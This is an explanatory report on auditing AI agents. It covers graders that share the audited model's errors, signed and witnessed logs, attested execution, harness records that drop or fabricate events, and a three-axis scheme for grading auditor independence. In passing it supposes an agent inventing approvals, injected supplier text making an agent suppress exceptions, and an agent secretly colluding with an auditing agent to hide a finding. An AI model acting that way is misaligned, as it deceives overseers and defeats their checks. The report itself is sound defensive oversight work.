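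Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

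Using the most capable grader available may make the problem worse. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. But a weak grader would make more mistakes of its own, so the auditor has to consider both the grader's accuracy and its similarity to the model being audited.

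These studies used exam questions, classification tasks and written answers rather than audits of agents, so the correlation for an auditor that grades refund traces could be higher or lower than 0.44. Human graders would help somewhat, since Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth about four to six independent votes on the same kinds of question.

### What tampering each kind of record reveals

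The retailer wants to know whether staff approved a $450 refund before the agent paid it. The vendor's log contains an approval at 10:02 and a payment at 10:04. How much this proves depends on who could have changed the log.

If the only record of an approval is the agent's own account, the agent could have invented the approval. A log that the vendor's platform writes is better because the agent can't edit it, though the vendor still can.

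Digital signatures and hash chains make later changes to records easier to detect. Each entry has a signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. It also contains the hash of the previous entry, so altering one entry breaks the links after it. But if the vendor holds the key, it can rebuild and re-sign the whole chain so that it passes every check.

To close this gap, the vendor regularly sends the latest hash to independent witnesses, who record it with the time. If the vendor later rewrites an earlier entry, its chain will no longer match the hashes the witnesses recorded. Witnesses also make it harder to show one log to the auditor and a different one to the retailer. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a logging system for agents in which witnesses co-sign the log for this reason.

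The vendor could still invent an approval before it sends the hash. Attested execution defends against this. The agent runs inside a secure enclave, whose hardware signs a statement identifying the code it loaded, and only that code can use the log's signing key. If the statement matches the published hash of the audited build, the auditor knows that this build wrote the entries.

| Tampering | Agent's own account | Log that the provider controls | Signed log with outside witnesses | Signed, witnessed log from attested execution |
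|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent edits its record | Undetected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| The vendor or host rewrites old entries | Undetected | Undetected | Detected | Detected |
| The provider invents an entry before witnesses receive the hash | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected | Detected |
| An attacker breaks the enclave's own protection | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected |

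Attestation identifies the code that ran but doesn't show that the code behaved correctly. For example, a build that wrongly accepts forged approvals would still produce an authentic record of what it did.

### Authentic records with missing events

A log can pass all these checks and still omit a payment. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to the log of a coding agent's harness and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had sealed the false version.

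Records can omit events without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects any model reply that contains several tool calls, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that the saved records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified software.

Careful reading is a poor way to find such gaps. The researchers made one change to each of 115 records and asked language models whether anyone had altered them. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, caught 37% of the altered records.

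A second record, written outside the harness's control, worked much better. Dai and colleagues logged the traffic between the harness and the model, and the processes the agent started, then checked this log and the harness's own record against each other. On 84 new runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records. The tests covered short coding tasks, and the method assumes that whoever keeps the second record is honest. In all 16 agent frameworks that the researchers examined, only the harness wrote the record.

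Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm whose signed log lists three outgoing emails, while its mail gateway delivered four. The log's valid signatures don't show who sent the fourth email or whether anyone approved it. Zhao would have auditors call a claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. A single proven exception contradicts a claim that every action followed a policy. Supporting that claim requires evidence that no action is missing from the records. If there isn't enough evidence for either verdict, the claim is undecidable.

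To support the claim that staff approve every refund above $200, the auditor would need more than a clean vendor log. They would also need a complete list of payments from the payment system and a list of approvals from a system the agent can't write to. Each approval should include the order and the amount, because a log entry recording that somebody clicked "yes" in the agent's chat window would not show what that person had approved.

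Partial exports cause similar problems. If the vendor's export stops at 10,000 rows, its hash will be correct for those rows but give no information about the rest. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to show whether the collection finished, which cases it covers, and what it leaves out. They cite a firm that had to exclude 82 web addresses from its own register because it might have read only part of each page. For 74 of them, reading had stopped exactly at the software's size limit.

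### Grading independence on three axes

Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme, published in September 2026, grades an audit from 0 to 3 on three axes. The principal axis covers who controls and pays the auditor, the substrate axis covers the models, tools and other components the auditor shares with the agent, and the evidence axis covers who could have altered the records.

| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
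|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model version, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the vendor hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed logs with outside witnesses |
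| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor | No shared learned components; an independent route to the data | Records from attested execution |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so even a regulator-appointed auditor would get 0 if it used the same model as the agent and accepted the agent's own account. If the vendor won't disclose which model the agent uses, the substrate grade can't exceed 1. The scheme also requires a named person to issue the final opinion, whatever AI tools the auditor uses.

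### The procurement agent

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the scheme to a hypothetical procurement agent, which checks that purchase orders, invoices and delivery records match, and flags exceptions. They compare three audits.

- **Self-attestation (0, 0, 0).** The agent writes a monthly report on its own exceptions.
- **Internal audit (1, 0, 1).** The firm's audit team repeats the matching with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs.
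- **External audit (2, 3, 3).** An outside firm uses another vendor's model and a program with fixed matching rules. The agent's records come from attested execution, with signatures and outside witnesses.

The table gives the chance, under their model, that each audit finds and reports a fault the agent has missed.

| Fault | Self-attestation | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
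| Text in a supplier's note makes the agent suppress an exception | 0% | 5.9% | 77.3% |
| A duplicate invoice has altered payee details | 0% | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| An operator rewrites the exception log afterwards | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| The agent and an auditing agent secretly coordinate to hide a finding | 0% | 0% | 77.3% |

Each figure is the auditor's chance of catching the fault multiplied by its chance of reporting a fault it caught. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an internal team reports 60% of its findings and an outside firm 90%. They also assume that 90% of a same-family grader's misses have the same cause as the agent's. With $p = 0.10$, such a grader catches only 9.9% of the faults the agent missed, so the figure for the internal audit is $0.6 \times 9.9\% = 5.9\%$. For the external audit, they assume that only 5% of misses share a cause with the agent's. The catch rate is then 85.9%,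 and the figure is $0.9 \times 85.9\% = 77.3\%$.

The 90.0% figures also depend on the assumption that the fixed rules always catch the duplicate invoice and the witnessed log always reveals the rewriting. The internal audit scores zero on the last two faults because, under the model's assumptions, provider-controlled logs can't reveal them.

All of these figures are modelled rather than measured. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that the 5.9% could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7% under other plausible assumptions. The 77.3% falls to 45.8% if the external audit's graders are no more diverse than Kohli's panel on faults that the fixed rules can't settle. The model also leaves out false alarms and anything the human auditors find through their own checks. It shows how a competent team could add very little if its tools fail in the same cases as the agent, but it doesn't show that internal audits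 catch only 6% of faults.

Adding more graders from one family calls for similar caution. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, some faults fool every grader, so a larger panel can't push the miss rate below a floor. A reviewer, Toeda, pointed out that the correlation between pairs of graders doesn't determine that floor. With the same individual miss rate and correlation, nine graders could all miss 4.64% of faults or only 0.94%, depending on how the errors arise. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this and now treat their floor as an upper limit.

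### Problems with using the lowest grade

The argument for using the lowest grade is that anyone seeking an undeserved pass needs to compromise only one axis. If an operator can rewrite the logs, even an excellent grading model will examine false evidence.

Ghanem and Al-Bander's test of the rule on all 64 combinations of grades supports it less strongly than this argument suggests. They compared each combination's grade with its detection rate for the fault it handled worst. The lowest grade ranked the combinations about as well as the average of the three grades and slightly worse than their product. Its main advantage over the average was that it overstated protection in 26.6% of combinations instead of 92.2%. The product overstated protection even less often but understated it more often.

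The grades on different axes also have no common scale, so a 2 for evidence isn't necessarily worth the same as a 2 for substrate, which undermines fixed thresholds. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest at least 2 on every axis for high-risk systems. In their model, an audit with 2 on every axis detects the fault it handles worst 45.8% of the time. An internal team with separate tools and attested records (1, 3, 3) would fail that threshold but detect its worst-handled fault 51.6% of the time. They call their thresholds placeholders until someone measures detection by planting faults in real agents. A buyer should therefore ask for all three grades, which the scheme requires auditors to publish.

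### Measures that are practical now

The refund auditor is well placed to keep a second record because it controls the sandbox. Its relay can save every message between the agent and the model, and its mail server and mock payment tool can log every email and refund. The auditor checks these logs against the vendor's trace, and the trace against the logs. This requires some programming and storage but no new technology. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the second record needed to be only about 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, although their storage method took up 2.78 times as much space.

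If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the auditor can ask the vendor to route its traffic through a gateway the auditor controls. The model developer's stored copies of the calls may provide another check. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of 708 calls, and all matched their ledger exactly. Perhaps not every provider keeps copies, though.

Programs that check the payment ledger aren't affected by a forged email thread, though their rules can contain mistakes. When grading requires judgement, the auditor can use a model from another family, but people should still check a sample of its grades.

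The auditor should also measure how many faults the grader misses by giving it traces with known faults, mixed with clean ones. The faults should be ones that fooled the agent, because obvious errors that the agent would never make reveal little about the mistakes the agent and grader share. If the grader misses 50 of 100 such faults, people should read many more of the traces it passed.

The retailer could require signing and outside timestamps, both established methods, in the contract for the vendor's logs after release. It should also keep the payment processor's statements, which the vendor doesn't write. Comparing them with the agent's log each month would expose any refund the log omits.

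Attested execution is harder to apply to the refund agent. The vendor could run its harness in an enclave, but the model runs on the developer's servers. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer isn't ready for production use at frontier scale. The retailer would gain little by waiting for such proof to check the claim about the $200 limit, because the auditor's own payment ledger already records how much the agent paid.
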